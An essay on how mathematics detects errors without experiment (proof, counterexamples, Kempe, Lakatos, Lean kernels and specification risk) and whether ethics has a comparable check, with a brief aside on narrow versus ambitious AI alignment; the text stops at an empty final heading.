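# Mathematics as a model of knowledge growth without experiment, and whether ethics has a comparable check

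## What does it mean for knowledge to grow without experiments?

Mathematical results last unusually well. Textbooks still print Euclid's proof, from about 300 BC, that there is no largest prime number, and nobody expects an experiment to overturn it. Mathematicians do try out examples, now sometimes billions of them by computer, but they do not count a general claim as established until somebody has proved it by reasoning. Ethics makes similarly little use of experiment, but its record looks quite different. Aristotle wrote a generation before Euclid, and philosophers still read his ethics as one side of an unsettled argument. This raises the questions of how mathematicians find out that they are wrong with so little help from observation, and whether moral philosophers have a comparable way to find out that they are.

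David Chalmers made a rough numerical comparison of progress in mathematics and philosophy in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). He measured progress by collective convergence to the truth, meaning that more of a field comes to agree over time on the right answers to its big questions. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert posed 23 problems. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians have solved about ten of them to everyone's satisfaction and partly solved another seven. None of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* has led to universal agreement, and almost none has come close. Chalmers's own short list of big questions includes "What are the fundamental principles of morality?" Two lists are a small sample, and Chalmers conceded that a proper test would need regular surveys of many fields going back a century or two, which nobody ran.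 Some people also object that whenever philosophers settle a subject it becomes a separate science, as physics and psychology did, leaving only the unsettled questions in philosophy. Chalmers doubted that enough questions had been settled this way since 1809 to close the gap.

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) surveyed the current views of 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those invited. Asked for the best general theory of ethics, 37.0% accepted or leaned toward virtue ethics (good character comes first, roughly Aristotle's view), 32.1% deontology (some duties hold even when breaking them would do more good) and 30.6% consequentialism (the right act is the one with the best results). Respondents could endorse more than one theory. Of those who answered the question, 25.0% endorsed only virtue ethics, 19.7% only deontology and 21.4% only consequentialism.

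There has been some moral convergence, and Chalmers gives the example of whether all people are equal, though he thinks philosophers moved along with the rest of society on that question. Agreement can spread through a profession for reasons that have little to do with anyone finding a mistake. Knowledge growth also requires people to build on results they have not worked through themselves, as mathematicians constantly do when they cite one another's theorems. According to *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), philosophers divide up their labour in much the same way but remain highly suspicious of taking each other's findings for granted, which makes it hard to combine small answers into large ones.

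### Checks in mathematics and in ethics

A check is any procedure that can show a claim or an argument to be mistaken. The familiar kind uses empirical feedback, which corrects a belief by observation or experiment. A doctor who believes that a drug lowers blood pressure can give it to patients and measure their blood pressure. Internal feedback corrects a belief by reasoning alone. For example, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives 41, 43 and 47 for *n* = 0, 1 and 2, and all of these are prime. It gives primes for every whole number up to 39, and a reasonable person might conclude that it always will. But at *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. This is a counterexample, a single case in which a general claim fails, and it refutes the claim despite the forty primes before it.

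Checking examples, however many, cannot establish a claim about all numbers, but a proof can. A proof is a chain of steps from axioms to a conclusion in which every step follows a stated rule. An axiom is a statement accepted without proof within the system. For example, a proof can show that the sum of two even numbers is always even. Any two even numbers can be written as 2*a* and 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b*, which equals 2(*a* + *b*) by the distributive law, taken here as an axiom. This is twice a whole number, so it is even. This short argument covers infinitely many cases, and a reader who doubts it can point to the step that seems wrong.

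A set of claims is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. Claims outside mathematics can be checked for consistency too. Suppose Ann believes that people must keep every promise, that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and that anyone who has two duties has a duty to do both. She then promises one friend to be in Leeds at noon and another to be in Bristol at noon. Her beliefs now imply that she has a duty to be in both cities at once and that she has no such duty. Ann can learn without an experiment that at least one of these beliefs has to change.

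Ethics includes questions such as whether Ann may break one of her promises. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and how anyone could know them. It includes questions such as whether two people who disagree about Ann's promise could both be right. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. On their view, torturing a child for fun would still be wrong even if everyone came to approve of it. Anti-realists deny this, and many trace morality to human attitudes or agreements.

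In the 2020 survey, 62.1% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26.1% toward anti-realism. They were more evenly split on whether abstract objects such as numbers exist, with 38.4% favoring Platonism, the view that they do, and 41.9% favoring nominalism, the view that they do not. This split does not seem to have stopped mathematicians from proving any theorem. Agreement in mathematics must therefore come from something other than a shared view of what numbers are, and the obvious candidate is the way mathematicians check their work.

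### Four questions about a check

Checks differ a good deal in quality, and four questions bring out most of the difference.

1. Can it reject a claim that its author wants to keep? The number 1,681 is fatal to the claim about primes however fond of it anyone was. A check that consists in asking oneself whether a cherished view still feels right will seldom have that effect.

2. Do opponents accept its verdict? People on both sides of the argument about primes can multiply 41 by 41. Compare a well-known objection to consequentialism, on which it can be right to push a man off a footbridge to his death if his body will stop a runaway trolley and save five others. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, 56.0% said that one ought not to push him, but 22.0% said that one ought to, and a consequentialist among the latter will not regard the case as a counterexample at all.

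3. Does it show which assumption failed? Ann knows that her beliefs clash. She could give up the rule about promises, the rule about impossible duties or the rule for combining duties, and the contradiction is equally compatible with each repair. A bad step in a proof is easier to deal with, since it has a place on the page.

4. How much does it cost to run? Multiplication takes seconds, while experts may need months to go through a long proof. To try out a moral outlook on a whole society could take generations, and the cost of a mistake would fall on the people living in it.

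A check can do well on one of these and badly on another. Ann can find her contradiction with almost no effort and cannot wish it away, but it gives her little guidance about what to believe next.

### Narrow and ambitious alignment

How well ethical claims can be checked matters in practice for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right aims. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguished two versions of that effort in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. In the narrow version, an AI system learns a person's immediate goals, such as scheduling an appointment. In the ambitious version, it learns what she would want over the very long term, well enough to carry on without her if she died tomorrow or, if humanity disappeared, to rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. More generally, narrow alignment means getting an AI system to do its tasks as its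 users intend, within limits they accept, and ambitious alignment means getting it to act on a correct or fully worked-out account of what is valuable.

People who set research priorities have to divide money and talent between ambitious and narrow value learning. If ethics has a check nearly as good as proof, researchers could hope to catch the errors in an account of value before a powerful system acts on it. If it has none, a wrong account might survive every test they know how to run, which is a reason to prefer the narrow aim. In any case, Christiano concluded in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* that narrow methods would significantly simplify the control of even superintelligent systems.

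### Locke, Hume and Ross on the analogy

People have long hoped that ethics could become as secure as mathematics. John Locke, in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), counted only mathematics and morality as sciences capable of demonstration, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Moral Philosophy*. His main example was the proposition "Where there is no property there is no injustice", which he thought as certain as anything in Euclid. *Notes on Hume's Treatise* reconstructs the proof from definitions. Property is a right to something, and injustice is the invasion or violation of that right, so where there is no such right there can be no injustice.

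Locke argued that moralists had fallen behind geometers partly because they have only words to work with, whose meanings vary from one speaker to the next, whereas a geometer can draw a triangle and go over it as often as he likes. Moral ideas are also more complex, so people leave out parts of them without noticing. He thought careful definitions would fix much of this. He was less hopeful about the desire for esteem, riches or power, which leads people to adopt the fashionable opinion first and look for arguments afterwards.

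Locke's proof takes no resources to check, and opponents can accept it, but it rules out very little. A defender of private property and someone who wants to abolish it can both agree to every line. Locke even allowed that a man might give the name "justice" to taking what others have honestly earned, since the idea and its logical relations would stay the same under any label. That may be right, but people argue about whether the taking is wrong, and the definitions don't settle that. Locke's friend William Molyneux pressed him twice in the autumn and winter of 1693 for the full moral treatise he had promised, but Locke never wrote it. Scholars disagree about how to interpret this. Some think his views on morality were inconsistent, while *Locke on Morality and Religion* argues that he saw no insuperable practical obstacle to the project beyond limited time and effort.

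David Hume thought it hopeless to try to demonstrate moral truths. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* published in 1740, he remarked that nobody had managed to "advance a single step in those demonstrations". His first argument is that moral beliefs move people to act and reason by itself does not, so moral beliefs cannot come from reason alone. Hume said the only way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that reason is inert, and many of his opponents have denied it.

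Hume also argued that demonstrative reasoning only discovers relations between things, and that guilt must lie in something else. His example was a sapling that springs from an oak's acorn, overtops the parent tree and kills it. All the relations present when a child murders a parent are present here too, yet nobody blames the sapling. One could object that the sapling has no will, but Hume answered that the will only causes the killing and leaves the relations as they were. This seems too quick, because what the child knew and intended is surely part of what he did. Hume's positive view was that anyone who examines a wilful murder will find passions, motives and thoughts, but no further fact that is its viciousness, until he looks within himself and finds a feeling of disapproval.

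In the section's closing and most famous passage, Hume observed that writers on morality reason for a while about what is and is not the case, then slide without notice into what people ought and ought not to do. He argued that the "ought" is something new, and that these writers should explain how it could follow. This is a useful check on individual arguments because it exposes missing premises. It is less clear that it separates ethics from mathematics, since geometers cannot derive geometrical conclusions from nothing either and rely on axioms to supply the missing premises.

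W. D. Ross proposed that ethics does the same. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good* (1930), he listed duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. He called these prima facie duties, meaning that each counts in favour of an act and becomes a person's actual duty unless a weightier one opposes it. He wrote that the existence of such duties is self-evident, "just as a mathematical axiom" is, and that people learn both in the same way. A child sees that two matches and two matches make four, sees it again with balls on a wire, and comes to grasp that two and two must make four. Someone who sees that she should keep this promise, and then that one, comes to grasp that keeping promises is, as such, a prima facie duty. Critics treated Ross harshly in the middle and later decades of the twentieth century,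 but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts the book among the century's most important in moral philosophy.

Ross acknowledged a limit to the comparison with mathematics. If a triangle has two equal sides, it has two equal angles, and no further fact about the triangle can change this. Acts are different, because the same act can keep a promise and leave an accident victim without help. Ross can remove Ann's contradiction by weakening her first rule, so that each promise only counts in favour of keeping it. But one might call his principles axioms with hardly any theorems, and Ann can't deduce from them which city to go to. She has to use judgement, which in Ross's view never yields more than a considered opinion.

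The axioms themselves are open to dispute. G. E. Moore held, on Ross's reading, that one can see immediately that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Ross asked his readers to imagine that keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good and that breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. He did not find it self-evident that one should break the promise, and said he had genuinely tried to see it the other way and failed. Two careful philosophers had used the same faculty and reached opposite answers. Ross thought that ethics has no sense-experience to appeal to in such a case. Its data are the moral convictions of thoughtful people, and the theorist can only compare them with one another and remove the contradictions, a procedure close to what philosophers now call reflective equilibrium. Ross admitted that he had no proof for readers who did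 not share his certainty about promises and could only ask them to reflect again.

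## How does proof let mathematicians catch their own errors?

A reader can find the mistake in a proof without knowing whether the theorem is true, because she only has to check whether each line follows from what came before.

A very old example is the proof that √2 is irrational, which means that no fraction of whole numbers is equal to it.

1. Suppose √2 = *a*/*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers with no common factor above 1.
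2. Squaring both sides and multiplying by *b*² gives 2*b*² = *a*².
3. So *a*² is even.
4. So *a* is even.
5. Write *a* = 2*k*. Then 2*b*² = 4*k*², so *b*² = 2*k*².
6. So *b*² is even, and therefore *b* is even.
7. Now *a* and *b* have the common factor 2, which contradicts line 1. So no such fraction exists.

Only line 4 takes much thought. An odd number has the form 2*m* + 1, and its square, 4*m*² + 4*m* + 1, is also odd. So a number whose square is even can't be odd.

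Now suppose somebody adapts the argument to √12, a number about which most people have no opinion.

1. Suppose √12 = *a*/*b*, where *a* and *b* have no common factor above 1.
2. Then 12*b*² = *a*².
3. So 12 divides *a*².
4. So 12 divides *a*.
5. Write *a* = 12*k*. Then 12*b*² = 144*k*², so *b*² = 12*k*².
6. So 12 divides *b*², and therefore 12 divides *b*.
7. Now *a* and *b* have the common factor 12, which contradicts line 1.

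Line 4 relies on the rule that if 12 divides a square, it also divides the number that was squared. A reader who doubts this can try a few small squares and soon find that 12 divides 36 but not 6. The rule is therefore false, and the proof fails at line 4 and again at line 6, which uses the same rule.

Finding the error doesn't settle whether √12 is irrational. It is, and the argument can be repaired by using divisibility by 3 instead of 12, since 3 divides a square only when it divides the number squared. With 4 in place of 12, the same bad step would "prove" that √4, which is 2, is irrational. Two people who disagree about √12 can both see that 6 is a counterexample to line 4.

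### Kempe's four colours

Something similar happened on a larger scale with the four-colour conjecture, which holds that any map can be coloured with four colours so that countries sharing a border always differ. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister and mathematician, published a proof in 1879. His plan was to remove a country with at most five neighbours, which every map has, colour the rest, and put the country back. He then only had to show how to free a colour when the neighbours already used all four.

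Suppose an uncoloured country has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. Starting from the red neighbour, we mark every country we can reach by passing only through red and blue countries. If the blue neighbour is not marked, we swap red and blue throughout the marked countries. The red neighbour turns blue, which frees red for the country in the middle. If the blue neighbour is marked, the marked countries separate the green neighbour from the yellow one, so we can free green by starting from the green neighbour and swapping green and yellow in the same way.

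Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem failed in the case of a country with five neighbours. This case needed two colour swaps, and Kempe assumed that if each was harmless by itself, he could do both. In 1890 Percy Heawood produced a map of 25 countries on which the two swaps together give neighbouring countries the same colour. Heawood's map can still be coloured with four colours, so it refuted Kempe's proof but did not disprove the theorem. Kempe acknowledged the mistake. Heawood used the rest of Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough, and in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four are, relying heavily on a computer.

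Heawood's objection is as clear as the one to line 4, but nobody raised it for eleven years. Being able to check a proof does little good until someone competent checks it.

### How experts read proofs

Mathematicians almost never write proofs out in full. They leave out steps that their readers can supply, and they rely on one another's theorems. Kerber (2010), in *Proofs, proofs, and proofs*, likens what they write to a plan for a proof. Mathematicians generally assume that somebody could expand the plan into a complete formal proof if necessary.

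In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston recalled that as a graduate student at Berkeley he was at first highly suspicious of the way people cited results. But when he asked about one, they could explain the proof or send him to somebody who could. They also knew which published theorems were false and which published proofs were incomplete, so a newcomer who relied only on the journals would have been worse informed than one who asked around. Thurston thought people are not very good at checking whether a proof is formally correct, but quite good at noticing where it might be weak. Part of this skill comes from experience. Mathematicians know the fallacies common in their own area, such as a division by zero hidden in the algebra, and according to Kerber they know where they have to be careful.

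Thurston's example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Experts quickly believed the proof because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The journal received Thurston's essay in October 1993, and that December Wiles announced that the review of his manuscript had revealed a problem he had not yet solved. He and Richard Taylor found a way round it in September 1994. The experts had been right about the theorem and most of the approach, but they had accepted a proof that was still incomplete.

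Thurston was also defending his own work on three-dimensional spaces, which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had named as an example of speculative mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote his essay often forget this. Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he had steered the discussion away from the need for "truth in advertising" and for proofs in the written record. They have a point, since knowledge shared only in conversation is hard for outsiders to test and may be lost when the people who have it die. But Thurston's description of how experts find errors can be accurate even if the system ought to be tidier.

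Hume also noticed the social side of proof. Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, quote his remark that a mathematician's confidence in a new proof grows each time he runs over it, grows further when his friends approve, and is greatest when the learned world applauds. His friends' approval should raise his confidence only if they would have noticed a mistake.

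### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

From about 1885 to 1935, a group of geometers in Italy worked out much of the theory of algebraic surfaces, which are shapes defined by polynomial equations. Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques led the group at first, and Francesco Severi dominated it later. The group increasingly relied on geometrical intuition about what happens in a typical case. Colleagues with the same training found the arguments convincing, but some of the results were wrong. In 1946, for example, Severi claimed that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. Other geometers later constructed surfaces of degree six with more, and in 1996 Wolf Barth found one with 65.

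Oscar Zariski, who had studied in Rome, tried to set out the school's results in a 1935 book and lost confidence in many of the proofs. He, André Weil and others then rebuilt the subject on modern algebra. Much of the old work survived, including Enriques's classification of surfaces, but during the rebuilding it was hard to know which results were safe to use.

This qualifies Thurston's account. Experts who share an intuition also share its blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that a proof is sound. Ross's reliance on the convictions of thoughtful people seems to have the same weakness. The geometers had one advantage, though, because anybody who doubted Severi's figure could try to construct a surface and count its nodes.

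It is hard to tell how often errors of this kind get into print. Martin and Pease examined a sample of discussions on MathOverflow, where research mathematicians answer one another's questions, and found that someone acknowledged an error in 37% of them. But people on MathOverflow are thinking aloud, so this figure is no guide to the error rate in journals. Measuring that rate properly would require rechecking a random sample of papers in full. Errors in widely used theorems are likely to be found sooner than errors in papers that hardly anyone reads, so the rate for the results that matter most is probably lower than average.

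### Hales and the exhausted referees

A journal editor sends a proof to referees, experts who advise on whether it is correct and worth publishing. Some proofs are too long for this to work well. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Aberdein and Ashton (2023) note in *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* that its proof took up thousands of pages in several hundred articles by dozens of people. Computer calculations make proofs even harder to referee.

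In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 300 pages of text plus computer programs and a large body of calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who worked on it for about four years. Their chairman then reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations, and that they had no energy left to continue. The *Annals* still published the proof in 2005.

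Hales wasn't satisfied with 99% certainty, though people in most fields would be. In 2003 he had started a project to write out the whole proof, calculations included, in a form that a computer could check step by step. He and his collaborators finished in 2014 and published their account in 2017. The computer check confirmed that the theorem was true, as the referees had believed, and settled the doubt they had been unable to resolve.

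### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

Experts usually fill the gaps in a proof by asking the author, which works only if they understand the answers. This failed with the abc conjecture, which concerns whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *c* that have no common factor, such as 1 + 8 = 9. Let *d* be the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. In this example the primes are 2 and 3, so *d* is 6 and *c* is larger than *d*, which is unusual. The conjecture is that for every positive number ε, however small, *c* is greater than *d* to the power 1 + ε in only finitely many cases.

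Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University claimed a proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012. That November, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that an argument is a proof only if its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them was Mochizuki's job. This is a fair rule for when other people should rely on a result, but it is too strict as a definition of proof, because an argument can be correct even if nobody has the patience to check it.

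*Latest on abc*, a post on a Columbia University blog, describes the difficulty experts had in checking the argument. It depends on an inequality, Corollary 3.12 of Mochizuki's third paper, which follows from a theorem whose statement alone takes five and a half pages. The theorem's proof amounts to the remark that everything follows from the definitions and references, and a reader must work through nearly 500 pages to judge that remark. A few people close to Mochizuki said they understood the proof, but they had little success explaining it to anyone else.

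In 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, reported a gap at Corollary 3.12 that they considered fatal. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. In April 2020 two of his colleagues announced that a journal based at his own institute, with him as chief editor, would publish the papers. According to a later post, also called *Latest on abc*, Scholze said that his judgement had not changed, and Kiran Kedlaya, another number theorist who had spent years on the papers, saw little change in opinion since 2018. In 2026 most specialists still regard the conjecture as open and the theory as flawed, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician in Kyoto, is organising a research year for 2027 and 2028 to bring people together on related, undisputed ideas.

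Mistaken claims of this importance are usually rejected sooner. In the summer of 2010, a paper gave a plausible argument that P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Martin and Pease recount that specialists went through it together on a blog, and that the author soon withdrew it.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Leonardo de Moura began Lean in 2013. An author who uses it types the statement of the theorem, then builds the proof, often with short commands such as one that simplifies an equation. Lean expands these commands into a complete proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that contains the rules of logic. The kernel accepts the proof only if every step obeys those rules. An author who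 tried the bad argument about √12 would get stuck at line 4, because no combination of the rules leads from "12 divides *a*²" to "12 divides *a*".

Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the programs that build the proof can have bugs without putting the result at risk, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The idea is about fifty years old. Paulson (2026) describes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* how Robin Milner designed a programming language so that the rest of a proof assistant could create theorems only by applying the kernel's rules of inference.

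The kernel can be faulty. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that any positive whole number eventually becomes 1 if one keeps halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The kernel had accepted the disproof. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it exploited a missing check, and that on 28 July another user exploited the same gap in a short proof of a plain contradiction. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so this was as bad as an error in a kernel can be. The developers had a repair ready within an hour of the report.

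The disproof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language. Nanoda accepted it because of a different bug, which its developers had fixed the week before, so only users with an old copy were exposed. Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, De Moura reported that a deliberate search had found more bugs in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had used these bugs to publish a false theorem, so they aren't quite the kind of case Paulson meant, but they do suggest that a second checker is worth having.

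By October 2026 Lean came with four extra kernels. De Moura writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can never accept a contradiction. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked it, which makes the argument slightly circular. A user must also trust the compiler that turns a kernel into a working program, so the developers wrote a version of con-leche in a second programming language, reasoning that two compilers are very unlikely to have the same fault. None of this gives absolute certainty, but several programs that different people wrote in different ways would now have to accept a false proof for it to go unnoticed.

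### What a proof assistant cannot check

A kernel can check that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but not that the statement is the one the author intended. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk".

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is never equal to *c*ⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because the kernel would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes a statement trivially true is more dangerous. If an author mistyped the conditions so that *a* had to be both above 5 and below 5, no numbers would satisfy them. The statement would then be true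 only because it applies to nothing, and the kernel would accept a very short proof.

An expert can spot a mistake like this in a two-line statement, but other statements are much longer once their definitions are included. A company called Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. It argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is reasonable evidence against a random error in a definition, which would probably make such a delicate theorem false, but it would not help against an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

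People can also misjudge what a correct Lean file covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, and Xena reports that of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, whereas the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" might easily assume it. (The authors of three of the papers without Lean code have since retracted them because of a sign error.)

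Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had AI agents compare Anthropic's Lean proof of the theorem with the papers behind it. The final statement was correct and properly excluded zero, but some of the intermediate results were narrower than the published ones or used different definitions. Lean's approval therefore covers Fermat's theorem but not every result in those papers. OpenAI's proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow also passed Lean's checks, but mathematicians are debating whether it answers the original problem, as Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports.

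Careful checkers therefore verify the statement separately from the proof. When a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, the organisations that checked it certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People could read the statement themselves, although the proof was too long for anyone to read.

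### The four questions applied to proof

Checking a proof can show that an argument fails even when its author wants to keep it. Wiles had worked in secret for seven years and had announced his success to the world, but he still had to admit that there was a hole in his proof. A failed proof does not show that the claim itself is false. The four-colour conjecture remained open after Kempe's proof failed, and refuting a claim requires a counterexample or a proof of the opposite.

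Opponents nearly always accept the verdict. This is easier because they only have to agree about something small, such as whether 12 divides 6, and can set aside their views about the theorem. The abc dispute is notorious partly because it is so unusual. A complete formal proof of Corollary 3.12 would probably end it, although the two sides might then argue about whether the formal definitions capture what Mochizuki meant.

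Proof is best at locating errors. Heawood could point to the second swap, and Scholze and Stix to a numbered corollary. An error that has been located is not always easy to fix, and mathematicians needed another 86 years to prove Kempe's theorem.

The effort needed to check a proof varies enormously. Hales's proof wore out twelve referees and then took more than a decade to formalise, whereas de Moura told Superinteressante that an AI system had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Even then, the Xena post's author ran out of memory when he tried to check the 13 million lines on his own computer, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. Most of the time and money comes from the people who run the check. The error in Kempe's proof stood for eleven years without harming anyone.

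## What happens when a counterexample meets a theorem?

Heawood's map refuted Kempe's proof but did not disprove the four-colour theorem. A counterexample can also contradict a theorem itself, even one that mathematicians think they have proved. They must then give the theorem up, restrict it, or deny that the counterexample is the kind of object the theorem covers.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wrote the best-known study of this choice, *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963). It is set in an imaginary classroom, where a teacher and advanced pupils argue about a single formula. Lakatos's footnotes show that real mathematicians had taken many of the pupils' positions.

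The formula concerns polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750 that the number of corners (*V*) minus the number of edges (*E*) plus the number of faces (*F*) always seemed to be 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a pyramid with a square base, 5 − 8 + 5 = 2.

### Cauchy's proof

Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof in 1811, which the teacher presents in three steps.

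1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and has a surface of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. This changes only *F*, which falls by one, so it is enough to show that the flat network has *V* − *E* + *F* = 1. The cube now gives 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals across the faces until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube's five remaining squares need five diagonals, giving 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
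3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one corner. Neither changes the total. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the whole network also had 1, and the solid had 2.

A pupil objects to step 3. If we remove a triangle from the middle of the network, we lose a face but no edge or corner, so the total changes. The teacher replies that we should remove triangles from the border. The pupil then finds an order of removing border triangles from the cube's network in which the eighth removal takes away two edges and no corner, and leaves two separate triangles. The teacher weakens the claim again, to say only that some order works. Cauchy thought it was trivial to find one, but Lakatos dates the first proof that one always exists to 1941.

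These objections expose a flaw in the proof but don't refute the formula, since the cube still gives 2. Lakatos calls such a case a local counterexample. It refutes a lemma, one of the smaller claims that make up a proof, just as the number 6 refuted line 4 of the argument about √12. A global counterexample refutes the theorem itself.

### Solids that break the formula

| Solid | Description | *V* − *E* + *F* |
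|---|---|---|
| Hollow cube | A cube with a smaller cubic cavity sealed inside it | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 |
| Picture frame | Four bars that meet at slanted (mitred) corners around a square opening | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 |
| Small stellated dodecahedron | A spiky ball whose faces are twelve five-pointed stars that pass through one another | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 |

Louis Poinsot pointed out in 1809, two years before Cauchy's proof, that the formula fails for the small stellated dodecahedron. Simon Lhuilier published the hollow cube and the picture frame as counterexamples in 1812–13. He got the idea for the hollow cube from a friend's mineral collection, where he saw opaque crystals inside translucent ones. Yet as late as 1890, Ernest de Jonquières insisted that Cauchy had proved the formula for all polyhedra.

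### Giving up and explaining away

One pupil, Gamma, thinks the class should abandon the formula and try something else, because a single counterexample, the hollow cube, is enough to refute a general claim. If the hollow cube is a polyhedron, he is right that the claim about all polyhedra is false. But the formula works for prisms, pyramids and many other solids, and anyone who drops it will not find out why.

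Another pupil, Delta, says the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron. He argues that a polyhedron is a surface and that the hollow cube has two, one inside the other, so it is two polyhedra. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Somebody then joins two triangular pyramids along an edge, which makes a single surface with 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, and Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at each edge. To exclude the picture frame, he requires that through every point in space there is a plane that cuts the surface in a single polygon. No plane through a point in the frame's opening does this. De Jonquières actually proposed that condition, and Lakatos notes that it also excludes some dented solids that have no hole.

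Delta's opponent Alpha asks why Delta does not just define a polyhedron as anything for which *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. Richard Baltzer suggested almost exactly this in 1860. No counterexample could then refute the formula, but it could not predict anything about a solid either, because we would have to count the solid's vertices, edges and faces before we knew whether it was a polyhedron.

A third pupil, Beta, accepts that the frame is a polyhedron but treats it as an exception, which Lakatos calls exception-barring. Beta says that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, and when the teacher reminds him of the joined pyramids, he excludes those as well. But it is hard to know when the list of exceptions is complete. A large cube with a small cube on the middle of one face has no cavity, tunnel or awkward join, but it gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Beta also tries restricting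 the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. This is much safer, but it leaves out plenty of solids that obey the formula, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2). The restriction also has no obvious connection with Cauchy's proof, which contains no mention of convexity.

Rho, a fourth pupil, says it is a mistake to see twelve star-shaped faces on the small stellated dodecahedron. The middle of each star is hidden inside the solid, and only its five triangular points show. Counted as a solid with 60 triangular faces, it has 32 corners and 90 edges, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Lakatos calls this monster-adjustment. Martin and Pease explain that Delta redefines "polyhedron" to exclude a solid, while Rho redefines "face", one of the terms used to define a polyhedron, so that the solid is no longer a problem. Poinsot switched to Rho's kind of reading and wrote in 1858 that the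 formula held for every polyhedron, including the star-shaped ones. Both counts are correct, and Rho's only apparent reason for rejecting the stars is that they conflict with the formula.

Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, agrees with Lakatos that monster-barring, exception-barring and monster-adjustment share a weakness. People who use them do not look at how the proof works, so even after changing the definition, they do not know whether the formula is true of everything that remains.

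### Finding the step that failed

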